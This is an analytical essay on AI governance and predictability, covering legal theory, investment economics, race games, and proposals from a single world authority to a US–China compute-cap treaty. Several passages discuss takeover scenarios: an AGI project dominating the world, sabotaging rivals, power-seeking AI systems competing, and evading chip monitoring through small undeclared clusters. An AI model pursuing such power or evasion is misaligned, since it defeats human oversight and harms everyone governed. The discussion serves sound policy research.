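# Can AI governance be predictable without a single global authority?

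## What predictability means in AI governance

AI governance is the mix of laws, treaties, technical standards and company practices through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. No world government oversees it. Parliaments, regulators, international organisations, standards bodies and AI companies all make rules, and the rules overlap. Much of the debate about this arrangement concerns safety, meaning whether it can keep powerful systems from doing serious harm. Predictability concerns whether anyone can plan under it. A *frontier developer*, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose models, commits money years before it knows what the law will require of the finished system. A defence ministry has to guess what its rivals will have built by the time its own equipment enters service. A common view is that only a single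 body with the final say worldwide could give these planners the knowledge they lack. Whether that is right depends first on what they need to know.

### The four questions

Legal philosophers have long counted predictability among the main reasons for governing by law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes several versions of this view. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted governments to announce their rules beforehand, so that people could foresee "with fair certainty" how officials would use their powers and could plan their own affairs accordingly. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought that secure expectations give people "the power of forming a general plan of conduct". The legal theorist Lon Fuller listed eight requirements: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should follow the declared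 rules.

Fuller had in mind a state with courts and police. His list covers whether officials keep to the rules and leaves out whether one's neighbours will, presumably because the state sees to that. Between states nobody does. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that without a sovereign authority states are unsure both whether anyone will enforce an agreement and what the other parties intend. A definition that fits AI therefore has to include the conduct of others. Predictability, in the sense used from here on, is how well an actor can foresee the answers to four questions:

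1. Which rule applies?
2. How long will it last, and how can it change?
3. Will others comply?
4. What follows a breach?

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and anyone can read it. But by Roberts and colleagues' count, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. Because the text is non-binding, states can easily foresee that ignoring it has no consequence, but they can't rely on each other to follow it.

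A rule can also be predictable even if it changes. Legislators designed the US Clean Electricity Production Credit, a subsidy, to phase out once emissions from electricity fell below a level fixed in advance. A power company could not know the date, but it knew to watch emissions. A rule that has stayed the same for ten years but that a minister may revoke overnight is a worse basis for planning, even though it has been more stable.

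Predictability also depends on how precisely a rule is worded. A speed limit is clearer to a driver than a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and a numerical threshold on training computation is likewise clearer to a developer than a duty to take adequate precautions. Vaguer rules let officials respond to cases that no one foresaw, but they require developers to predict an official's judgement as well as read the text.

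### Predictable rules and good rules

A predictable rule can still be unsafe or unfair. The philosopher Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well. He also argued that a legal system built on racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle meet the requirements of the rule of law better than any enlightened Western democracy does. McIlwaine criticizes this passage in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*.

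AI rules can also be predictable and still be harmful or unfair. If every government honoured a worldwide rule that let anyone train any model without testing it, and no one could amend that rule for fifty years, it would do as well as possible on all four questions but might be a disaster. A rule that permanently reserved advanced AI for two countries could do equally well while being grossly unfair to the rest.

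Fuller, however, thought that legality and decency tend to go together, because even vicious regimes hesitate to write cruelty into general, public laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this link tentative and controversial. Even if Fuller was right about cruelty, his observation offers little reassurance about AI rules, because a bad one is at least as likely to come from ignorance or laxity as from malice, and lawmakers are not ashamed to publish a lax rule.

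Predictability may also deserve less weight when the planner is a government. For a private person, knowing the law in advance is part of being free. A state's liberty hardly matters as much as a person's, and a state that signs treaties already knows its obligations better than most citizens know theirs. Predictability helps governments mainly because they can hold back more safely when they can count on their rivals to do the same. That is a large benefit, but it depends on what the governments are holding back from.

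### Who plans, and how far ahead

Frontier developers and their financiers have the longest commercial horizon. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to a Sightline Climate report cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), but investors expect it to earn money for much longer. "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election," a Wall Street executive says in Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026). By August 2026 New York had put a temporary moratorium on large new data centres, Pennsylvania and Texas had added regulatory hurdles, and legislators in dozens of other states had introduced restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast by the rating agency Moody's that six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, would spend roughly $785bn on capital projects in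 2026, and puts their data-centre lease commitments above $1.2tn. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley expected no nationwide moratorium but worried about the accumulation of local decisions that federal policy cannot reach. So uncertainty can be considerable even in a country with a strong central government.

States planning their defence look even further ahead, and they most need to know whether other states will comply. AI has both civilian and military value, and governments treat it as a source of advantage. The United States restricted semiconductor exports to slow China's AI development, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that such controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. A published limit on military AI is of little use to defence planners unless they can tell whether other states observe it.

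Regulators have to plan ahead, judging whether a law drafted this year will fit the systems on sale when it takes effect. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) describes how the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 caught many EU policymakers unprepared, even after years of work on AI. They had to rework their approach while the AI Act was still in preparation, and Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that it is law.

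Some firms build on other companies' models, such as a small business that sells record-keeping software to hospitals in five countries. It may need to plan no further ahead than the length of a customer's contract, but it depends on the rules for both its own product and the underlying model, and it can influence neither. Schiff notes that companies have repeatedly asked legislators for clear definitions and harmonised rules so that they don't have to satisfy many inconsistent ones.

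### What uncertainty costs

An invented example shows how uncertainty about rules affects a decision to build. A developer is considering a $10bn data centre that will be worth $18bn if the present rules stay and $6bn if they tighten. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will learn which one it faces in a year.

If the firm builds now, it has an even chance of bringing in $18bn or $6bn, which averages $12bn. Subtracting the $10bn cost leaves $2bn. If it waits a year and builds only if the rules stay, it has an even chance of gaining $8bn or nothing. That averages $4bn, or about $3.6bn after discounting at 10 per cent for the delay. So the firm waits, even though building now would be profitable on average. With these figures, it would build now only if it put the chance of the rules staying at about 85 per cent or more.

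The calculation assumes that the opportunity will not lose value while the firm waits. If a rival would take enough customers in the meantime to bring the centre's value under the present rules below about $14.4bn, the firm should build now and take the risk. That is probably part of the reason companies were spending so heavily in a year of moratoriums. But a firm that knew today whether the rules would tighten could expect $4bn, compared with $2bn for one that builds without knowing. The whole difference comes from the case in which the rules tighten and the informed firm stays out, so advance notice of a strict rule is worth money even to a company that dislikes it.

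Bernanke (1983) gave an early statement of this trade-off in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. When investors cannot undo a project, they weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they would gain by waiting. An event with unclear long-run implications makes waiting more valuable, so investment falls until investors understand the event better.

A government can remove a firm's reason to wait by committing to a rule. In the invented case, it might fix an intermediate rule under which the centre is worth $12bn for certain, the same as the average before. The firm then builds at once, since $2bn now is worth more than $2bn in a year. But it is worse off than when it could wait and see, so certainty does not always benefit a business.

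*Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) works out what such a commitment costs the government. In the paper's opening example, a firm pays 6 to invest and receives a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, plus any subsidy the government grants. Each unit of subsidy costs the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until the second period. The cheapest plan that makes early investment worthwhile is to pay 8 if the unit cost is low and nothing if it is high, at an expected cost of 4. But if the government cannot tie payment to the date of investment, the firm does better by waiting to learn the unit cost. To prevent this, the government has to promise more similar amounts, 5 if the unit cost is low and 3 if it is high. The average subsidy is still 4 and the firm's expected profit is still zero, but the government's expected cost rises to 5.5 because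 it now also pays when the unit cost is high.

The model is about subsidies, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to AI safety rules, but its logic still applies. Anyone who promises not to adjust a policy gives up the chance to adjust it when the facts change, and in AI the facts change quickly. Companies and policymakers ask for both certainty and flexibility, but to some extent they have to choose between them.

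It is harder to say how often regulatory uncertainty stops construction. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes a company statement that the project would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. This looks like the invented firm's behaviour. But OpenAI was also cutting back its spending plans before a public listing, and *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Regulation may have been one of several reasons for the pause, or a convenient one to give.

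### Three ways to arrange authority

A *single authority* would be one body with the final say over AI rules worldwide and the power to enforce them. No such body exists. The idea is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level and can solve major global coordination problems. *Multilateral governance* means rules that several states make together, usually by treaty or through an international organisation. *Polycentric governance* means rule-making by many partly independent centres, such as states, regulators, standards bodies and companies, none of which has the final say. This idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes each centre as holding its own lever and watching the others.

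An agency whose powers come from a treaty among states that remain sovereign is multilateral, though it may be mistaken for a single authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An "IAEA for AI" built on such a treaty would be multilateral too, even though Roberts and colleagues treat that model as the most centralised of the current proposals. A treaty can also be one centre among many in a polycentric order.

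AI governance is currently spread across many institutions. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*. Most other international texts are voluntary, including the OECD and G20 principles and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The United Nations has an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva in summer 2026, according to Brookings (2026). The EU and national governments pass laws that bind companies, and several governments run institutes that study the safety of advanced models. Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish standards that are voluntary unless legislators make them compulsory. Companies have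 their own associations, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which four large technology firms founded in 2023.

Roberts and colleagues describe global AI governance as a weak "regime complex", a set of institutions with some links between them and no hierarchy. Several standards bodies cover the same ground, so companies can choose the one that suits them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warns that incompatible regulatory models "increase uncertainty and erode trust". Chatham House observes that most international institutions lack the means to constrain states and companies. This evidence suggests that a planner today will often struggle to tell which rule applies, and can expect few consequences when an international rule is broken. It is unclear whether this is because there are many authorities or because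 each one is weak.

There are three competing views on how to make AI governance predictable. Supporters of a single authority hold that only a body able to overrule and punish everyone can make rules that others will count on. Supporters of a verified treaty hold that the leading states can bind one another without giving anyone final authority, if outsiders can check what each state is doing. Supporters of polycentric governance hold that many overlapping authorities can gradually build dependable expectations. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes starting this process with domestic and bilateral arrangements while binding global coordination is out of reach.

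Six disputed points decide between them:

1. *Would a single authority be predictable?* A body strong enough to enforce any rule may be strong enough to change any rule, including the ones people planned around.
2. *Can inspectors detect cheating in time?* A treaty gives little assurance if they find a secret project only after it has succeeded.
3. *Can an agreement last while the technology changes?* Fixed limits may become obsolete, and limits that are easy to revise may promise very little.
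4. *Do AI companies keep promises that no one enforces?* A polycentric order relies on such promises wherever the law is silent.
5. *Do overlapping rules converge?* If they do, a firm that meets one set has mostly met the others. If they drift apart, every new authority adds to the guesswork.
6. *Will the leading states bind themselves?* Unless they do, a strong treaty has no parties that matter, and a single authority could come about only by force or by one state's dominance.

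## The case that only a single authority can supply it

The classic argument for a single authority comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." He imagined people living with no common power over them. They could promise to leave each other alone, but each would keep the promise only when he thought it safe, and it would seldom look safe with nobody to punish a breach.

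In Hobbes's argument, distrust is enough to start a conflict, even among people who aren't wicked. Someone content with a small farm still has a reason to attack his neighbour, because the neighbour may be planning to attack him, and because people who only defend themselves eventually lose to those who expand. Hobbes listed greed and the love of reputation as further causes of conflict.

Hobbes's argument is also about planning. He counted as war any period in which people have no assurance that others won't attack, just as foul weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. Then there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain", since nobody builds or farms for a return that someone else may seize. People may know exactly what they have all promised, but they can't foresee whether anyone will keep those promises or what will happen to those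 who don't.

Hobbes considered and rejected weaker remedies. A league of a few people gives no security, since a small addition to either side is enough to decide the fight. Members of a large alliance who keep their own judgement quarrel over how to use their strength. Even an alliance that accepts one commander for one war falls apart once the enemy is gone. He concluded that everyone must permanently hand over their power to one person or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same.

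It is less clear whether this applies to states, and Hobbes himself had doubts. He wrote that kings face each other in the "posture of gladiators", with forts on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But because kings protect their subjects' industry, he thought, their subjects do not suffer the misery of people without any government. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell later argued, in 1917, that states claiming absolute sovereignty were living in Hobbes's war of all against all, and that they should leave their external relations to an international government (Anta, 2022, *Bertrand Russell*). Whether Hobbes's argument applies to states depends largely on how well a state can still protect its people. Frontier forts could keep an invader off the farms behind them, but they would not protect anyone from an engineered disease, or from an AI system that a rival had released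 before making it safe.

### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) generalized the idea of a world sovereign. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to resist. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party has a reason not to.

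A singleton could be a world state, but Bostrom also counts a moral code that can enforce itself without a government. Suppose the code tells its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. If enough people adopt it and can see who is complying, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread worldwide.

This breadth makes the argument for a singleton easier to accept but less useful to supporters of a single authority. If all that singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, it is nearly true by definition that the world needs one to solve them reliably. That doesn't mean one body must have the final say, because many governments that jointly punished anyone who broke a shared rule might also count as a singleton. Supporters of a single authority also have to show that such joint enforcement would not develop, or would develop too late.

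Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually emerge, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He is less sure that it would be good. A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours or copy their better ideas, but neither could happen under a bad singleton because it would have no neighbours.

### The vulnerable world

Some technologies could make it very dangerous to do without strong global governance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".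 He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world's present condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. They also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when vital security interests are involved. People and governments have varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

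Of the kinds of black ball Bostrom describes, the "safe first strike" bears most directly on relations between states. During the Cold War, a superpower that attacked first could expect the other to retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Every state would then have a strong reason to strike, even though all would prefer that nobody did. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. He considers the solution trivial under effective global governance, which could prohibit the destructive use and inspect as intrusively as necessary.

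A race can be just as dangerous when nobody wants to attack. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to be sure. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't. Bostrom suggests that the leading developer in a race to superintelligence could face a similar choice between releasing a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

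States could try to postpone the problem until a black ball appears. Bostrom replies that there may be little or no time between a danger becoming obvious and the last moment for dealing with it, whereas international agreements can take decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. This argument is probably the best answer to anyone who hopes for a self-enforcing norm.

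Bostrom's hypothesis gives a reason for very strong enforcement of a few rules, but it leaves open who should enforce them, so it does not establish the need for a single authority. The governance he has in mind would have to suppress arms races and control the most dangerous technologies, but it would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. It could come from a world government, powerful multilateral institutions, or one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency. Bostrom treats the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on whether stronger global governance would be good. A world government might fall under the control of a pernicious ideology, with no outside example to show people a better way.

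### A race that is run once

A small game shows why an enforcer seems necessary. Two powers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or race. The invented figures show how much each power values the result, with the first power's figure first.

| | Second power restrains itself | Second power races |
|---|---|---|
| **First power restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
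| **First power races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first power expects the second to hold back. It gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. If it expects the second to race, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back, so it still races. The second power reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Exchanging promises beforehand would not change these figures, so it would not change either power's choice, which is Hobbes's point about covenants.

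Suppose an enforcer imposes a penalty *p* on any power that races. Against a rival that holds back, racing is then worth 5 − *p*, which is less than the 3 from restraint once *p* exceeds 2. Against a rival that races, it is worth 1 − *p*, which is less than the 0 from restraint once *p* exceeds 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the other power does. Both powers hold back and get 3, so the enforcer never has to punish anyone. If the enforcer caught only half of all offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to have the same effect on average.

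An authority that can impose only weaker penalties can make conduct harder to predict than no authority would. If the penalty is below 1, both powers still race. If it is between 1 and 2, each power wants to do the opposite of the other. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a lone racer gets 3.5 and two racers lose 0.5 each. A power will race if it expects its rival to hold back and hold back if it expects its rival to race, so neither can predict what the other will do. With no enforcer, each could at least predict that the other would race. This is an argument for giving an enforcer enough power, if there is to be one.

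The result depends on the figures. Suppose the leaders of both powers believed that racing alone carried an even chance of a disaster they valued at zero. The expected payoff from racing alone would fall from 5 to 2.5, and a power confident of its rival's restraint would hold back without any penalty. It would still race if it expected the rival to race, so the two would need assurance about each other more than punishment. The game also stops after one move, whereas supporters of a treaty point out that powers that meet repeatedly can punish each other.

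### Order supplied by the strongest state

The enforcer might also be an ordinary state that is much stronger than the rest. This is the idea behind hegemonic stability theory. Eichengreen (1996) calls the economist Charles Kindleberger the theory's father in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*. Kindleberger was trying to explain the depression of the 1930s, and he held that the world economy between the wars was unstable because no dominant power was both willing and able to stabilise it.

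In particular, nobody would lend to countries in a panic once other lenders had stopped. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes the financial crisis that was spreading from Austria in 1931. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, was too new and too small to stop it. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France did not yet recognize their international responsibilities. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

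A dominant power may provide this service out of self-interest. Suppose that keeping order costs 10 and is worth 20 to the world. If the benefit is spread evenly over twenty countries, each gains 1, and none will pay 10 for it. But if one country is large enough to gain 12, it will pay the whole cost and still come out 2 ahead, even if the others contribute nothing. Similarly, a country with most of the world's AI industry might pay for inspections and penalties because it would lose the most from a disaster. One power can also act quickly. Kindleberger notes that a lender of last resort may have to move within hours, and that the International Monetary Fund took too long to decide. An AI emergency might also require a response within hours.

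The historical evidence for the theory is disputed. According to Eichengreen, the political scientist Robert Keohane questioned the theory's logic and its fit with the facts, and economic historians, including Eichengreen himself, blamed the troubles of the interwar years on poor cooperation and on imbalances peculiar to the period. He agrees with Kindleberger that financial markets are prone to panics, but leaves open whether leadership or cooperation is the better remedy.

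A dominant state provides order only while it wants to, and in 1931 the United States did not yet want to. With AI, the country that would gain most from orderly development may also be the one that would gain most from winning the race, so its self-interest could favor either. No one could subject it to the penalties it imposes on others. Anyone planning around its rules would also want to know whether it would keep its own word.

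### The first AGI project as a world government

States seldom give up sovereignty voluntarily, so supporters of a single authority also need to explain how one could arise. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes how this could happen without anyone agreeing to it. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might become a de facto world government.

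The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. The project then has to decide whose intentions the AGI should follow, and the obvious choice is its governing board's. Next, the AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. This gives the project such an advantage that it could dominate the world unless others stopped it quickly. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or sabotage any rival project. It could then decide for itself whether to give power back.

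This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. Forethought says that nobody currently knows any of these, but that the evidence does not rule out a process that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled a similar contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves. A single winner emerges if the leader can prepare an attack before the follower, which starts later, can prepare a defence. In one of their examples, if the units are days, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the follower is 15 days behind. The defence is ready on day 18, so there is almost no chance of a single winner. With an attack time of 6 days and a lag of 60, a single winner is nearly certain. The same model would apply to government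 projects if one successful attack decided the contest permanently. So even a large lead may not produce a world government if attacks are slow to prepare and defences are quick. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several powerful systems than with one, provided that the systems did not fight persistently.

It also matters who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Rival countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until that government shared its models. A group of governments would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power and might contain the entire chip supply chain.

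Forethought nevertheless finds that the prospect of world government strengthens the case for a multilateral project, led by a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone by multiplying its population. The coalition would give other countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise try to steal the models or bomb the project. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, and members would have to renegotiate it, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Forethought wants it to expire because it expects people to design a better permanent system after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

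Forethought presents this as work in progress and holds its recommendations weakly. It claims only that the possibility of world government makes these features more desirable. Even if it is right, a time limit would give planners only part of what they need. They would know when the rules might change, but they could hardly guess what the new rules would be, especially if superintelligent systems helped write them.

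### Russell's prediction

People have predicted before that a new technology would force a choice between world government and ruin. In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and monopolise all the major weapons of war. None of these had happened by 2000.

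Russell had hoped for the success of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it in December 1946. According to Anta, Russell argued the following year that war was inevitable if diplomatic pressure could not overcome Soviet resistance, but that it would be less destructive while the Soviet Union still had no bomb. In 1954 he called for a world federation with a monopoly of armed force, which he saw as the only long-run alternative to extinction.

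Russell seems to have underrated how well rival states could restrain each other. A 2021 article in UnHerd offers several explanations, some of them jokes. The serious ones include that mutually assured destruction made nuclear war unattractive, that most countries did not find a nuclear arsenal worth the trouble, and that the Soviet Union collapsed. In the game's terms, retaliation imposed the penalty that Russell thought only a world government could impose. The record is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that predictability requires a single authority, because Hobbes's concession about kings also held for nuclear powers. Throughout the Cold War, companies built factories and governments built power stations that would take decades to pay for themselves, with no world sovereign to reassure them.

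One reply is that the world was lucky. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the error. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. We can't tell from a single Cold War which view is right. The reply therefore weakens the objection but gives little positive support to the case for a world government.

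A better reply is that AI may differ from nuclear weapons in the ways that kept the peace. Deterrence works when the victim of an attack can still hit back, so it would fail if a leading AI project could disable its rivals' weapons before they knew what was happening. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest precedent for Forethought's scenario, and it did not produce a world government. But the bomb could not run an economy, watch every foreign laboratory or build its own successor, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years. A project whose AI could do these things might extend its lead every month, and could stop its rivals without threatening mass killing.

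This reply depends on the assumption that progress will be fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slower, or if rivals can copy each advance, the powers can act many times instead of once and respond to what the others did before. If progress is as fast as Forethought thinks possible, there may be no time to create a world authority by agreement. The authority would then resemble what Hobbes called a commonwealth by acquisition, whose subjects obey because the ruler could destroy them if they refused. Planners could be confident that someone would enforce the rules, but they would not know who would set them until the race was over.

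## The case for a verified treaty between states

Kindleberger believed that the world economy needed one dominant stabiliser. By the time Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* (1984), the United States was no longer as dominant as it had been in the 1950s, and no other country looked likely to replace it. Keohane argued that states could still cooperate through international regimes. These are the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in a field such as trade.

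He defined cooperation as governments adjusting their conflicting policies to each other, often under threat. This definition doesn't assume goodwill, and governments whose interests already agree have nothing to negotiate. By that definition, an arms race is an occasion for cooperation rather than proof that it is impossible.

Keohane started from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law permits the soot, the laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to stop it. Both end up $5,000 better off, and nobody has to order the factory to act. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, and states have none of these. Keohane reasoned that if the lack of these conditions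 prevents deals that would benefit everyone, institutions that partly supply them should make more deals possible.

Keohane thought information mattered most. Someone buying a used car offers less if he can't tell a good one from a bad one, so the owner of a good car may refuse to sell. Governments likewise discount the promises of a rival whose intentions they can't see. A regime gives them standards for judging each other's conduct, a place to discuss it, and often a secretariat that gives all members the same information. Keohane also thought a leaky government had an advantage, because outsiders can see whether its officials mean what they promise. A government that keeps its AI projects secret may therefore find it harder to get a treaty, even one it sincerely wants.

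Regimes also make bargaining easier, since members settle the general rules once and can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. And they give members more to lose from bad conduct. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a discriminatory tariff was a violation that entitled other members to retaliate, and it damaged the offender's reputation in later negotiations on other subjects.

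Keohane had examples of governments obeying rules they would have liked to break. The United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years, even though they limited its freedom of action, before abandoning them in August 1971. Trade rules weakened during the 1970s, but the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. He conceded that enforcement by individual members is "neither swift nor certain".

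This record comes from trade and money, where a wronged state can usually respond to a broken promise before the damage becomes irreparable. Keohane also held that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The United States set up the main economic regimes after 1945, when it was dominant, and states created the International Energy Agency in response to an oil crisis. His theory therefore gives more reason to expect an AI treaty to survive than to expect states to agree to one.

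### A race that is run again

Repetition changes the race between two powers, even if each round has the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 5 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. Let *d* be the weight a power puts on the next round relative to the present one. With a *d* of 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the treaty will collapse anyway, will have a lower *d*.

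Suppose that each power holds back until it catches the other cheating, and from then on always races. If the response takes *k* rounds, a cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. An honest power gets 3 throughout. Over all future rounds, the totals are:

- for honesty, 3 / (1 − *d*);
- for cheating, (5 − 4*d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*).

A power does at least as well by being honest as by cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which means that *d*ᵏ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The power must therefore care at least half as much about the round in which punishment starts as about the present one. This requires *d* to be at least 0.5 if punishment comes after one round, and at least about 0.84 if it comes after four.

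A government with a *d* of 0.8 would therefore stay honest under fast enforcement but cheat under slow enforcement. Honesty is worth 15 to it in total, while cheating is worth 9 if its rival responds after one round and about 16.8 if the rival takes four. Inspectors with no power to punish can keep such a government honest by shortening the delay.

Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each power expects the other to race in every round, neither gains by holding back alone, so permanent racing is stable too. A treaty can help by giving both governments a reason to expect restraint, which is close to what Keohane meant by "stable mutual expectations". The threat to punish cheating by racing forever is also somewhat doubtful, because carrying it out would cut the punisher's own payoff from 3 to 1, and a cheater who expects forgiveness has less to fear.

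The result does not hold if the cheater's lead becomes permanent before punishment starts. The cheater then gets 5 in every round, an honest power gets 3, and no value of *d* makes honesty the better choice. Patience, which normally supports restraint, here makes cheating more attractive because a patient power cares more about a permanent lead.

If the lead becomes permanent only with probability *q*, honesty is the better strategy when (1 − *q*)*d*ᵏ is at least 0.5. With a *d* of 0.9, this holds for a *q* of up to about 44 per cent if punishment takes one round, but only up to about 24 per cent if it takes four. *q* presumably also rises with the delay. A treaty is therefore weakest in the scenario Forethought fears, where one project can quickly put itself beyond anyone's reach. The treaty's designers can try to stop development well before that point, or find a punishment that works almost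 immediately.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for stopping early is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The draft agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control and cause human extinction.

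Any state could join the proposed coalition, but an Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the daily work under the Council, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

The central rule is a compute cap, a limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in arithmetical operations (FLOP). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the permitted amount to train its V3 model.

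Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility, where monitors could check how the chips are used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A small undeclared cluster would also be a slow way to evade the caps, since 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

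A cap on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

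The caps make it very clear which rule applies. The research restrictions are much less clear, because someone has to judge whether a line of work would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and the technical body could redraw the boundary. The body's Director-General could also change the caps immediately in an emergency, although the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. The agreement would have no end date, but members could leave on a year's notice.

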